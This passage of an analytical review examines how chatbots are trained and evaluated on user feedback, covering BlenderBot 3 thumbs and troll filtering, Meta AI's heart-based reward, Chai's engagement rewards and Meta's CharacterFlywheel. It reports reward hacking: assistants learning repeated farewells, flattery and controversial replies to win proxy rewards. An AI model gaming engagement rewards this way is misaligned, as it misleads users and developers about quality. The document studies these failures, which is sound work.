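The rating scale also limits how uncertain the averages can be. No score can fall below −3 or exceed 7, so scores vary most if every conversation gets one of these extremes. For SAQL-RNN's average of 5.17, the largest possible standard deviation is

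√((7 − 5.17) × (5.17 + 3)) = 3.87 points

For SAQL-Reg-E2E's average of 6.53, it is 2.12 points. The standard error of the difference between the models is therefore at most

√((3.87² + 2.12²) / 200) = 0.31 points

The actual difference was 1.36 points, more than four times as large. If the conversations were independent, chance variation between them cannot explain why raters preferred SAQL-Reg-E2E.

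The conversations were probably not independent, however, because each rater would have held many of them. If ten raters held them all, and their personal preferences between the two models had a standard deviation of 2 points, their average preference would have a standard error of 2/√10, or 0.63 points. The difference of 1.36 would then be only about twice the standard error, and another ten raters might easily have shown a much smaller preference. To reduce this error, the team would have needed more raters rather than more conversations with the same ones.

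The live results may also be noisy. Cohen and Boutilier report that explicit praise and complaints are about ten times rarer than other messages, and they give no margins of error for the changes. In the basketball experiment, praise rose by 15.6% over a full season, the only reported change that was not statistically significant. The 32% increase in praise for SAQL-RNN is larger, but the animal test was much shorter.

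### Whether users liked the longer conversations

Refusals and other uncooperative answers, such as "No" to "Do you want to hear more?", also rose by 112% in the live results, which could count against the new policy. Cohen and Boutilier say they expected this, because the policy took more risks with its questions and users often kept talking about animals after refusing one.

Refusals rose by more than the extra questions can explain. If conversations had 30% more turns and the chatbot ended 20% more of its turns with a question, it asked about 56% more questions per conversation (1.3 × 1.2 = 1.56). Refusals rose by twice that, and cooperative answers by only 8%, so users cooperated with a smaller share of the questions than before. Every "No" also adds a turn, so some of the extra length is users declining what the chatbot offered.

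The increase in praise is also hard to interpret. If the team counted praise per conversation, the amount per turn barely changed, because praise rose 32% and conversations were 30% longer. The fall in complaints is better evidence that users were happier, because longer conversations give people more opportunities to complain. But the complaints included "Stop", which some users may say only because they have finished.

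The choice of control also limits the result. The older animal system was already designed to make conversation, so the test compared two conversational chatbots. In the basketball experiment, the control was the ordinary assistant, which just answered the question, and complaints went up. Szpektor and colleagues concluded that some users want only a direct answer. SAQL-RNN may have been better at conversation without being what those users wanted.

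Google could have learned more by asking a random sample of users for a rating, or by checking whether they came back to talk about animals again.

### Predicting live results from users' behaviour

A more recent approach trains the offline metric on users' behaviour instead of raters' scores. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, did this at Meta for an assistant already in use. They trained a classifier to predict whether a user would return within six hours of a session. For each new version of the assistant, they generated replies to 4,832 stored conversations and scored them with the classifier. Finally, they used the results of live experiments to calibrate the scores, converting differences in score into predicted changes in engagement over seven days.

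To make the test fair, the researchers stopped changing the method before using it to predict the results of eight new A/B tests, which included 113 comparisons between a new version and a control. The classifier's raw score predicted a rise in engagement where there was a significant fall, or the reverse, 31 times. After calibration, this never happened. Calibration also raised the F1 score, which is 100% only if a method finds every significant change and raises no false alarms, from 34.3% to 81.1%.

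Even a score trained on real users' behaviour could therefore mislead until the team checked it against earlier live results. The calibrated score was also less accurate when the two versions being compared were similarly capable, which is when a developer most needs help choosing. Li and colleagues use it to decide which versions to test live, and still rely on A/B tests to decide what to launch. Their method predicts engagement, so it would favour a chatbot that brings people back for any reason, even if they return because it didn't answer their question.

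## BlenderBot 3 and Meta AI: training on reactions to single replies

The MIT team concluded that people had voted too rarely to provide a good training signal. Meta has since trained on votes from far more people, collected through two public chatbots that let users react to each reply. This gave Meta enough votes, but the reactions still came from an unrepresentative minority of users and favoured certain kinds of reply.

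### Thumbs and reasons in BlenderBot 3

In August 2022, Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States on a public website. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes the feedback system. Every reply had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. After a thumbs-down, a menu offered five reasons: the reply was off topic or ignored the user, made no sense or was incorrect, was rude or inappropriate, looked like spam, or was bad in some other way. The chatbot then apologised and sometimes asked what it could have done better.

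*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) analysed 2.8 million replies from the first three and a half months. About 31% of users reacted at least once, but only 4.5% of replies got a reaction. The reactions were split almost equally between thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Most complaints were about replies that made no sense or were off topic.

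Both teams checked users' likes and dislikes by having three paid workers judge each reply in a sample. Shuster and colleagues report that workers agreed with 70% of likes and 79% of dislikes. But the team counted a reply as disliked if any one of the three workers disliked it, which raises agreement with dislikes and lowers agreement with likes. Xu and colleagues used a majority vote instead. By that measure, 90% of liked replies were good, compared with 82.5% of replies with no reaction and about 49% of disliked replies, so a dislike was much more informative about a reply's quality than a like. When workers and users disagreed, the workers weren't necessarily right, because users knew better what they had meant to ask.

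### Who presses the buttons

Even if every click is sincere, the clicks can misrepresent users as a whole through self-selection, because people decide for themselves whether to react. Suppose that 60% of 1,000 users are satisfied, and that 2% of the satisfied users and 6% of the dissatisfied ones click:

| | Users | Share who click | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 600 | 2% | 12 thumbs-up |
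| Dissatisfied | 400 | 6% | 24 thumbs-down |

Only 12 of the 36 clicks, or 33%, are positive, although most users are satisfied.

These click rates are realistic. Xu and colleagues' counts, combined with the workers' judgements, suggest that BlenderBot 3 users gave a thumbs-up to about 2% of good replies and a thumbs-down to about 6% of bad ones. This difference is why likes and dislikes were almost equally common even though workers considered 83% of replies good.

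Comparing two versions of a chatbot cancels this bias only if both versions get the same click rates. If a new version satisfies 70% of users and the click rates stay the same, 44% of clicks will be positive, and the developer will correctly conclude that it is better. But if another version satisfies the same 60% as before, and its warmer tone doubles the share of satisfied users who click, 24 of 48 clicks, or 50%, will be positive. This version will wrongly look like the best of the three.

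### Hostile and misleading feedback

Some BlenderBot 3 users were trying to provoke it. In about a quarter of conversations, the site's safety filter flagged more than 5% of the messages. Workers rated 46% of users' messages in these conversations as good, compared with 75% in the rest. A user who enjoys making a chatbot say something offensive may give that reply a thumbs-up.

Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested ways of filtering out false feedback. They took messages that paid workers had labelled safe or unsafe and divided them among simulated users, with about ten messages each. Half of these users were "trolls" who gave false labels. The researchers then trained a classifier on 200 of the messages and tested it on correctly labelled ones.

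All the filters start by training a model on part of the data and using it to predict the labels in the rest. A label that contradicts the prediction is suspect. The simplest filter removes suspect labels one at a time. Another removes everything from a user who has too many of them, and a third does both. The last gives each label a score that also depends on the user's other labels:

score = α × (agreement for this label) + (1 − α) × (average agreement for the user's other labels)

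Suppose α is 0.5 and the model gives a label an agreement of 0.6, which indicates uncertainty. The label's score is 0.75 if the user's other labels average 0.9, and 0.4 if they average 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter keeps the label from the reliable user and removes the same label from the unreliable one.

The table shows the classifier's error rate after each kind of filtering. Ordinary trolls reversed 80% of their labels. "Gaslight" trolls wrote only subtly offensive messages and labelled them all safe.

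| Filter | No trolls | Ordinary trolls | Gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspect labels | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspect users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Remove both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Combined score | 4% | 15% | 30% |
| Remove all troll data (ideal) | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Filtering by a person's whole record worked well against ordinary trolls, who repeat their behaviour, but every filter made the classifier worse against gaslight trolls. The model could not reliably detect their false labels because the training data contained no correctly labelled examples of subtle offence. When the filter removed suspect labels individually, only 29% of them came from trolls.

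Ju and colleagues also tried the combined score on real BlenderBot 3 conversations, and it identified bad user messages more accurately than judging each message alone. In that test, they did not check whether users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were honest. Xu and colleagues later filtered these ratings by removing users who disagreed with the model too often. A reward model trained on the remaining ratings matched workers' unanimous judgements 82.0% of the time, up from 80.7%. The gain is small, so either few users gave misleading feedback or the filter missed most of them. The filter may also have removed honest users with unusual tastes, as the method for cleaning Alexa ratings probably did.

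### What BlenderBot 3 gained from the feedback

A reward model trained on about 23,000 paid workers' labels reached 88.8% on the same test, although there were four times as many thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The test favoured the workers' labels because other workers had provided the labels used for scoring. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on the ratings, the workers' labels and existing data on offensive language, then used it to label the chatbot's old replies as good or bad. They trained the chatbot to imitate the good ones. For the bad ones, they used Cringe loss, which lowers the probability of each word relative to a likely alternative.

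In trials with a smaller version of the chatbot, training directly on thumbs raised the share of replies that the reward model classified as good only from 83.3% to 85.1%. The share rose to 89.5% when the team instead trained a reward model on the thumbs, used it to label all the replies, and trained the chatbot on those labels. Including the workers' labels and the safety data raised it to 90.4%. The thumbs were therefore most useful for predicting reactions to the replies that no one had rated. However, these figures come from the same reward model that supplied the final version's training labels, so they probably overstate its improvement.

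Tests with people are better evidence. After three rounds of training, workers rated 94.4% of the full-size chatbot's replies as good, up from 85.3%. On the public website, thumbs-up rose from 2.12% to 3.47% of replies and thumbs-down fell from 1.63% to 1.40%. The website figures come from only 957 conversations. If these had about a dozen replies each and were split equally between the two versions, the rise in thumbs-up is more than four standard errors, but the fall in thumbs-down is only about one. The true uncertainty is greater than these estimates suggest because reactions from the same user are not independent.

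Training on feedback did not make the small version safer. In the most hostile conversations, 64% of its replies were safe before this training and 60% after. The share rose above 99% when the team added examples of when to change the subject and when not to. In a test on conversations that the team had judged safe, the share of the full-size chatbot's replies that workers considered inappropriate fell from 1.3% to 0.4%.

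### Rewarding replies that users respond to

Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, used the same public conversations but not the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They trained classifiers to predict whether a user would answer a reply at all, write a long message, or sound positive or joyful. A small version of BlenderBot 3 then wrote 20 possible replies, and a classifier picked the one it scored highest.

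Paid workers compared the chosen replies with those of the original chatbot. The lead in the table is the percentage of comparisons won minus the percentage lost. A language model counted the controversial and unfriendly replies.

| Predicted response | Lead over original | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| Any answer | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
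| At least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| Positive, at least 5 words | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| Joyful, at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

The leads for long and joyful responses are statistically significant. Choosing replies that would get any answer at all did not improve the replies and made more of them controversial. Pang and colleagues suggest that controversial replies provoke people into responding. A long response may also be an angry one.

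Some of these side effects may be due to chance. The percentages are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests about 200 replies per method. If so, the fall in controversial replies from 17% to 8.5% is about 2.6 standard errors, but the rise to 24.5% is slightly under two, and the rise in unfriendly replies is only about one. Pang and colleagues also point out that fewer controversial replies are not always better, because a chatbot may be avoiding serious subjects.

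The result for joy seems to contradict the MIT experiment, in which people gave the lowest ratings to the chatbot trained on positive sentiment. But Pang and colleagues only chose among replies that the original chatbot might have given, so they could not change its style as much. Their workers also judged single replies, and constant cheerfulness is more tiresome over a whole conversation.

### Meta AI: predicting who will leave a heart

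Users of Meta's assistant, Meta AI, can press and hold on a reply to add a heart, which Meta calls a love reaction. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used these hearts as a training reward, partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to return. Each increase of ten percentage points in the share of first-day replies that a new user hearted was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week. If half of users would otherwise stay active, 8% higher odds would mean that about 52% do. The same increase in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds. This is only a correlation, since people who already like the assistant may be more likely both to leave hearts and to return.

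About 0.1% of replies get a heart, so a million ordinary replies would include only about 1,000 examples. The team therefore assembled a million conversations, 10% of which had a heart. They trained a reward model, P[Love], to predict whether the user would add a heart, based on the reply and up to ten earlier turns. Given one reply with a heart and one without, the model scores the one with the heart higher 85% of the time. A missing heart is weak evidence of dissatisfaction because nearly all satisfied users leave none.

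Hearts also rate single replies, whereas ordinary RLHF uses comparisons between two replies to the same message. To see how much this matters, Han and colleagues took a public dataset of comparisons, kept one reply from each pair and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these separate labels was only about 3% less accurate at predicting preferences than one trained on the pairs.

The team then tested P[Love] as an offline metric. For ten earlier versions of the assistant, they averaged P[Love]'s scores on replies to 10,000 fixed prompts and compared the averages with the changes in hearts in live A/B tests. The correlation was 0.95, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.80 to 0.99. The offline estimates for MILABOT had done much worse, but P[Love]'s task was easier because it was trained on the same kind of reaction it had to predict. None of the ten versions had been trained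 to get more hearts, so the correlation could be weaker for versions that had.

### More hearts and more goodbyes

Han and colleagues next trained three versions of the assistant with different weights on P[Love]. All three also had rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3), both based on paid annotators' judgements. In each round the assistant wrote four replies to a prompt and learned from the best one, with a KL penalty to keep it close to the original model. The A/B test covered at least a million prompts per version.

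| Weight on P[Love] | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Unsafe replies in safety tests | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

P[Love] correctly predicted the order of the three versions, but the gains are small in absolute terms. Hearts per million prompts rose from about 1,000 to 1,100 in one version and 1,280 in another. The larger gain is almost certainly not due to chance, but the smaller one may be. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain runs from about 1% to 19%, and it was calculated as if every prompt were independent, although one enthusiastic user can leave many hearts.

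Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but only differences between reward scores are meaningful. If the scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the differences of 0.07 and 0.25 mean that annotators would prefer the original version's replies about 52% and 56% of the time.

The assistant became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The training also had an unintended effect, because people often leave a heart when a conversation ends well. Replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one, and many of the replies that P[Love] scored highly were warm farewells. Both versions trained on P[Love] asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. The version that gave it more weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, especially when a user's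 message was unclear.

This is overoptimisation, because the assistant learned to produce farewells, which were a sign that a conversation had gone well. Han and colleagues limited the problem by lowering the weight, and suggest rewarding predicted hearts in future training only when a reply also scores highly for helpfulness.

P[Love] was also poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones. People left hearts on answers they believed were correct, but someone asking a question often can't tell whether the answer is true. Han and colleagues consider the score useful mainly for improving tone, and recommend separate checks of accuracy, helpfulness and safety before releasing a new version. OpenAI had a related problem with a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in its April 2025 update to ChatGPT.

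### Learning from what users write next

Users can also explain what was wrong with a reply in their next message, for example by writing "No, I wanted a shorter one." *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) reports 101 instances of such feedback in 223 conversations from a public collection covering 25 language models. About a third of the conversations contained at least one. Users rephrased their request 37 times, pointed out an error 31 times and asked for clarification 24 times. They expressed approval only 9 times, so this feedback is also self-selected. Users have a practical reason to correct a chatbot, because they may get a better answer, but none to thank it.

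Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a language model find the feedback. Only 43% of the passages it identified matched the manual labels, and it found 58% of the labelled instances. Some of its mistakes were debatable. For example, after a chatbot explained how it worked, a user asked "Can I make you on my own computer?" The model classified this as a request for missing information, but it could equally be a new question from a satisfied user.

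The team then trained language models on about 8,400 replies that users had approved of. A human judge preferred the trained models to the original ones in 69% to 82% of comparisons. But the original models had never learned to chat, so almost any examples of conversation might have helped. GPT-4 rated the largest model better than its original version 78% of the time after training on approved replies, and 75% of the time after training on random replies. The gap was four points when one reward model did the judging and six points with another. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning to converse, and only a little from choosing replies that users approved of.

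Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, made more use of what people wrote. In a collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations, 26.5% of user messages were further attempts at a request that included some feedback, and 1.25% were praise. Their method has three steps:

1. *Rewrite.* A language model revises the reply that the user objected to, following the user's feedback.
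2. *Filter.* A reward model discards revisions that score lower than the original, and a further check removes other low-quality examples.
3. *Train.* Direct preference optimisation makes the revised reply more likely and the original less likely. The chatbot also receives a summary of the user's preferences from past conversations.

A language-model judge compared each model's replies with ChatGPT's original ones. The starting model, a small version of Meta's Llama, won 32.5% of the time. It won 46.3% after training on rewrites made without the user's feedback, and 52.0% after training on rewrites that followed the feedback, so the feedback itself accounts for 5.7 of the 19.5 points gained. Using a reward model to choose which rewrites to learn from mattered more. Without that filtering, the gain was only 2.5 points.

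Ten people also compared replies and preferred the trained model to the starting one 72.6% of the time. They had not written the original messages, so they had to guess what the users wanted. A variant that used the summaries but no rewrites did about as well, at 74.0%.

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that using the content of follow-up messages, as well as whether they were positive or negative, improved performance on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

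*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) proposes a way to learn from a follow-up message without writing a new reply. In one example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer on whether water is wet. The chatbot answers yes but adds the words "water is wet", and the user complains. The method calculates how likely the model was to write each word of its reply, then recalculates this with the complaint included in the prompt. The training signal for each word is

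log(probability with the complaint) − log(probability without it)

Suppose the probability of continuing after "yes" falls from 40% to 5% when the model is given the complaint. The signal is log(0.05/0.40), or about −2.1, so training discourages the extra words. The word "yes" remains likely and gets a signal near zero. A thumbs-down would have applied to the whole reply, including the correct "yes".

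## Chai and Meta's character chatbots: engagement as the measure of quality

Companies that run companion and character chatbots often treat engagement as a goal in itself. People open these apps for company or entertainment, so developers count a long conversation or a return visit as a success. Microsoft took this view of XiaoIce, a companion chatbot it launched in China in 2014. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) proposes judging such chatbots by conversation turns per session, the average number of exchanges in one sitting.

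A chatbot can inflate this number with replies such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?", which invite another message. Zhou and colleagues therefore averaged it over one to six months of conversations with millions of active users. They argue that bland replies drive people away in the long run. Useful skills, such as playing a song on request, may shorten a session, they argue, but give people a reason to come back.

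Averaging over several months only partly solves the problem, because people who leave have no more sessions to count. Suppose a chatbot has 100 users, who each have 20 sessions. Half of them chat for 25 turns per session and the other half for 10, so the average is 17.5. If everyone in the second half leaves after one session, the average rises to 24.3, although the chatbot has lost 50 users. The average should therefore be read alongside a count of active users, which Microsoft also kept.

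XiaoIce's average conversation grew from 5 turns in 2014 to 23 in 2016. The average was still 23 in 2018, after the number of active users had grown from 150 million to 660 million. These figures don't come from an A/B test, and Microsoft was adding voice, images and new countries over the same years. Length is also hard to interpret as a measure of quality, because conversations between people averaged only 9 turns in Microsoft's own study, and XiaoIce would therefore score more than twice as high as a person. One text conversation with XiaoIce lasted over 29 hours. Microsoft limited sessions to 30 minutes to make users take breaks for their health, so even XiaoIce's designers did not think that longer was always better.

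### Chai: turning behaviour into labels

Chai Research runs an app on which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe how the company trained reward models on its users' behaviour. Paying people to rank replies is slow and expensive, and they may find it hard to judge which reply would keep someone else interested. The team took three kinds of label from the app instead:

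- *Continuation.* A reply counts as engaging if the user goes on to send at least K more messages. With K at 2, the last two replies in every conversation count as failures.
- *Retries.* Users can ask the chatbot to replace a reply. Any reply that a user replaced counts as a failure.
- *Stars.* The app asks users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars.

The continuation label is crude, since a user may stop for reasons unrelated to the chatbot's reply. With millions of examples, these stops matter little if they are equally likely after any kind of reply. But farewells nearly always come at the end of a conversation, so a model trained on this label should learn to score them low. Meta AI's love reactions were instead biased in favor of farewells.

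The chatbot was GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, which the team had trained further on novels because ordinary conversational data made it bland. It wrote four replies to each message, and the app sent the one that the reward model scored highest, without changing the chatbot itself. Choosing from 16 replies instead of four lengthened conversations by a further 13.6% but quadrupled the computation needed. When the team delayed replies by one second, conversations became 3% shorter, so engagement depends partly on things other than what the chatbot writes.

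Conversations were about 50% longer with a reward model trained on 24 million labelled replies than without a reward model. Each tenfold increase in training data added about 11 percentage points to this gain.

### Longer conversations and returning users

Average conversation length turned out to be an unreliable measure. On one day in October 2022, half of the app's 531,044 conversations had ten messages or fewer, but 0.1% had more than 5,000, which was enough to raise the average by at least five messages. The lengths of the long conversations roughly follow a power law with an exponent of 1.8. A distribution with such a tail has no finite average, so a larger sample would not give a more stable figure.

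Irvine and colleagues dealt with this by averaging only conversations of up to 100 messages. The limit makes the average stable, but if a better chatbot extends a 90-message conversation to 110 messages, that conversation is excluded and the average may fall.

In the more informative test, the team randomly assigned new users to the original chatbot or to one of three reward models, and counted how many were still using the app on the thirtieth day. The table shows changes relative to the original chatbot.

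| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Share of users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% ± 4.4 |
| The user does not retry | +3.6% | +24.7% ± 4.5 |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% ± 4.5 |

The label that increased conversation length the most improved retention the least. The retention gains from the two single labels differ by 12.6 points. Irvine and colleagues don't define their margins, but this difference is probably real, since it is about two standard errors if the margins are standard errors and about four if they are 95% intervals. The combined label's 5.6-point lead over the retry label could easily be due to chance. All the changes are relative, so if 10% of users would otherwise have stayed for a month, a rise of 30.3% means that 13% did.

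One possible reason is that a retry rejects one reply, whereas people continue conversations for many reasons, including to correct the chatbot. A developer who tested only for conversation length would have chosen the worst of the three models for retention. The paper's summary obscures this by stating that a gain of up to 70% in length "translates" to a gain of more than 30% in retention, although the model with the 30% gain lengthened conversations by only 16.8%.

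Star ratings were less useful for making conversations longer. Users gave four stars to 84.3% of the replies they rated and one star to 1.6%. A reward model that predicted whether a reply would get at least three stars lengthened conversations by 9.8%, and one that predicted at least two stars lengthened them by 8.7%. Predicting four stars added only 1.2%, which is within the margin of error. For conversation length, avoiding bad replies apparently mattered more than finding excellent ones. The team did not report how these models affected retention.

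### Meta's training cycle

Meta lets people create AI characters and share them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 successive versions of the model behind these characters, which began as a version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. The first seven preceded the public launch in July 2024, and Meta released the other eight between August 2024 and March 2025. Each version went through the same cycle:

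1. *Collect comparisons.* Meta sampled recent conversations, some from users and some from its own testers. Paid annotators then chose the more engaging of two replies.
2. *Fit reward models.* A preference model learned to predict the annotators' choices. Other models predicted what users would do, such as write again within ten minutes or leave a thumbs-up.
3. *Train the chatbot.* It first imitated replies that had scored highly, then learned by reinforcement learning against the preference model.
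4. *Test offline.* The reward models scored replies from the new version and the previous one to the same messages. The new version's win rate is the share of messages for which its reply scored higher.
5. *Test live.* Meta ran a seven-day A/B test, usually with 10% of users in each group.

Chai's rewards came directly from users' behaviour, while Meta's came mainly from annotators' opinions about what was engaging, with users' behaviour as the final test. Meta did not ask users in these tests to rate their conversations, so the results can't show whether people who used the characters more also thought better of them.

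### Engagement breadth and depth

Engagement breadth measures how regularly people use the characters. For each user, Meta calculated the share of days in the test on which the user engaged, then averaged over everyone in the group:

breadth = (1/n) × Σ (days on which user i engaged / days in the test)

Here n is the number of users in the group. Someone who engaged on two of the seven days contributes 2/7, and someone who never engaged contributes 0.

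Engagement depth measures how much people do once they engage:

depth = total engagement of all users / number of users with any engagement

The report doesn't specify the measure of engagement but gives the number of messages sent as an example. Because the divisor leaves out everyone who did nothing, a version that attracts casual users can lower depth. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 people in the control group send 50 messages each. Depth is 10,000/200, or 50. In the test group, a similar 200 people send 55 messages each, and the new version also tempts another 100 people to send 5 each. Depth is now

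(200 × 55 + 100 × 5) / 300 = 38.3

Depth has fallen by 23%, although the group sent 15% more messages and nobody sent fewer. A version that drives casual users away can raise depth in the same way.

This also weakens the A/B test. Random assignment makes the two whole groups comparable, but depth compares only the people who chose to engage, and the version being tested can influence who does. Dividing by everyone in the group would have avoided the problem. Breadth is calculated that way, but it counts a day with one message the same as a day with a hundred.

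### Offline and live results compared

The table shows the eight versions released after the launch. The live results are changes relative to the previous version, with approximate 95% margins.

| Version | Offline win rate, user traffic | Offline win rate, internal traffic | Live breadth | Live depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% ± 1.3 | +3.5% ± 4.4 |
| V9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% ± 1.0 | +1.4% ± 4.5 |
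| V10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% ± 1.2 | +3.8% ± 3.5 |
| V11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% ± 1.0 | +18.2% ± 2.5 |
| V12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.1% ± 0.4 | −2.9% ± 2.7 |
| V13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% ± 0.6 | +19.4% ± 2.3 |
| V14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% ± 2.4 | +11.2% ± 3.9 |
| V15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% ± 0.5 | +5.0% ± 1.0 |

Nie and colleagues state that seven of the eight versions improved both breadth and depth, but their figures show that six did, because V8's breadth fell slightly. Only four versions (V10, V11, V13 and V14) improved both by more than the margin of error.

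Some of the improvement came from pictures rather than better conversation. V9 let users ask the characters for pictures, which raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only version, about as much as V9's whole gain. In V10 the characters began to send pictures unprompted, and Meta names this as the main reason for that version's gain. Users may well have liked the pictures, but gains from pictures are not evidence of whether the preference model had learned to recognise a good reply.

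Across the eight versions, the win rate on user traffic correlates at 0.50 with the change in breadth and at 0.10 with the change in depth. With so few versions, the true correlation with breadth could be anywhere from weakly negative to strongly positive. Without V12, which had the highest win rate but did not raise breadth, the correlation with breadth rises to 0.85, so the win rate was a fair guide to breadth for the other seven versions.

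### What went wrong with V12

Nie and colleagues conclude that V12 was overoptimised, meaning that training pushed the chatbot towards replies that the reward model could not score reliably. Their main evidence is the gap between its two win rates. V12 won 70.7% of comparisons on users' conversations but only 43.7% on those of Meta's testers, a difference of 27 points. The next largest gap was 11 points, for V14. If V12 had simply become more engaging, it should have done better on both sets of conversations.

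An influx of casual users is unlikely to have caused the fall in depth, because new users would normally raise breadth, and breadth hardly moved. The fall is barely larger than its margin of error, so it is safer to conclude that V12 failed to improve on V11, whatever the reward model predicted.

The report also blames V12's heavy use of emojis. But its results table shows emojis in 16.7% of V12's replies to internal prompts, compared with 20.2% for V10, which did well.

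After V12, Meta adopted a rule that win rates should stay below 65%, and ideally around 60%. Nie and colleagues write that V13 to V15 kept to this rule and that engagement recovered. But V14 had a win rate of 68.1% on user traffic and the largest gain in breadth of any version. V11, at 66.5%, also did very well. The only failure, V12, was above 70%, but a single failure can't establish the win rate at which the risk begins. The gap between the two win rates distinguishes V12 more clearly from the successful versions, although that is also based on one case.

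### How well the reward models predicted people's choices

The reward models' low accuracy is a better reason to distrust high win rates. Meta tested each model on comparisons that annotators made after its training data ended. The models predicted 55% to 62% of annotators' choices when annotators judged replies to stored conversations, and 50% to 55% when they chatted with the character themselves. Guessing would have achieved 50%. One model trained on data up to September 2024 scored 50.0% on the interactive comparisons collected in November.

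Once Meta added the new comparisons to the training data, accuracy on the December batch of interactive comparisons recovered from 54.6% to 66.9%. The models therefore had to relearn what people preferred with each round, perhaps because each new chatbot produced new kinds of reply. Fresh conversations also helped train the chatbot itself. In an A/B test, reinforcement learning on messages from users of the latest version gave 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth than the same training on messages from users of earlier versions.

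These accuracies limit how high an honest win rate can be. Suppose that a reward model matches annotators' choices with probability a, whichever version they choose, and that annotators would choose the new version in a share p of comparisons. The expected win rate is

win rate = a × p + (1 − a) × (1 − p)

Even if annotators always chose the new version, the win rate could be no higher than the reward model's accuracy. The reward model from November 2024, when Meta released V12, was 62.8% accurate on the latest interactive comparisons in its training period, so a win rate of 70.7% would be impossible. On stored conversations it was 72.5% accurate, and at that accuracy a win rate of 70.7% would mean that annotators preferred V12 to V11 96% of the time. In Meta's tests before the launch, people had never preferred a new version more than 52.5% of the time.

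The more likely explanation is that the reward model's errors favoured the new version, as tends to happen when a chatbot is trained against a reward model. The calculation is rough, because replies from two different versions may be easier to tell apart than the pairs in the accuracy test. The calculation also casts doubt on the win rates of V11 and V14, two versions that users liked enough to come back to. An inflated win rate shows that the offline score has become unreliable, but the new version may still be better.

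The same tendency appeared before the launch, when Meta still asked people to compare each version with the previous one. People preferred the new version 50.2% to 52.5% of the time, while the reward models' estimates of its win rate were 53.6% to 57.6%.

Some of the reward models' apparent inaccuracy comes from the annotators, who often disagree about which reply is more engaging. To measure this, Meta had three annotators judge each pair of replies in a set. It then tested the models against one annotator's choice, picked at random, and again using only the pairs on which all three agreed.

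| Training data for the preference model | Accuracy, one random annotator | Accuracy, all three agree |
|---|---|---|
| None of these comparisons | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Only unanimous choices | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| One random choice per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% |

Training seemed to improve accuracy very little on the first test, but raised it by about four points on the second. Requiring annotators to agree therefore made the test more sensitive, but it didn't improve training, since a model trained on single, sometimes contradictory choices did just as well. A developer with a limited budget could collect one opinion per pair for training and use the extra annotators for the test set. But unanimous pairs are also easier to predict, so 71% overstates how well the model would predict a typical choice, and the test leaves out replies that people disagree about.

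### Why thumbs were unfit for direct optimisation

In a small study, Meta's predictors of thumbs-up and of continued conversation gave similar win rates to the preference model. Meta nevertheless decided against using them as rewards in reinforcement learning, after finding four biases in the thumbs:

- *Delayed reactions.* Users often ignored a clarifying question and left the thumbs-up on the answer that followed. The predictor therefore favoured long answers over questions, even when the chatbot needed to ask one.
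- *Endings.* Many thumbs-up came at the end of a conversation, along with thanks and good nights, so the predictor rewarded flattery and farewells.
- *Different kinds of conversation.* The ratio of positive to negative reactions varied widely between, for example, romantic role-play and requests for images. A predictor could score well by recognising the kind of conversation, without learning anything about good replies.
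- *Earlier turns.* The predictor gave too much weight to how satisfied the user already seemed, and too little to the latest reply.

The first two biases depend on the reply itself, so a chatbot can exploit them by writing longer answers or saying goodbye. The last two mostly waste the predictor's capacity. For example, if a user has been cheerful throughout, every possible next reply gets the same bonus, so the ranking of the replies doesn't change. Meta kept the predictors of thumbs-up and continuation only as extra scores for selecting replies to imitate.

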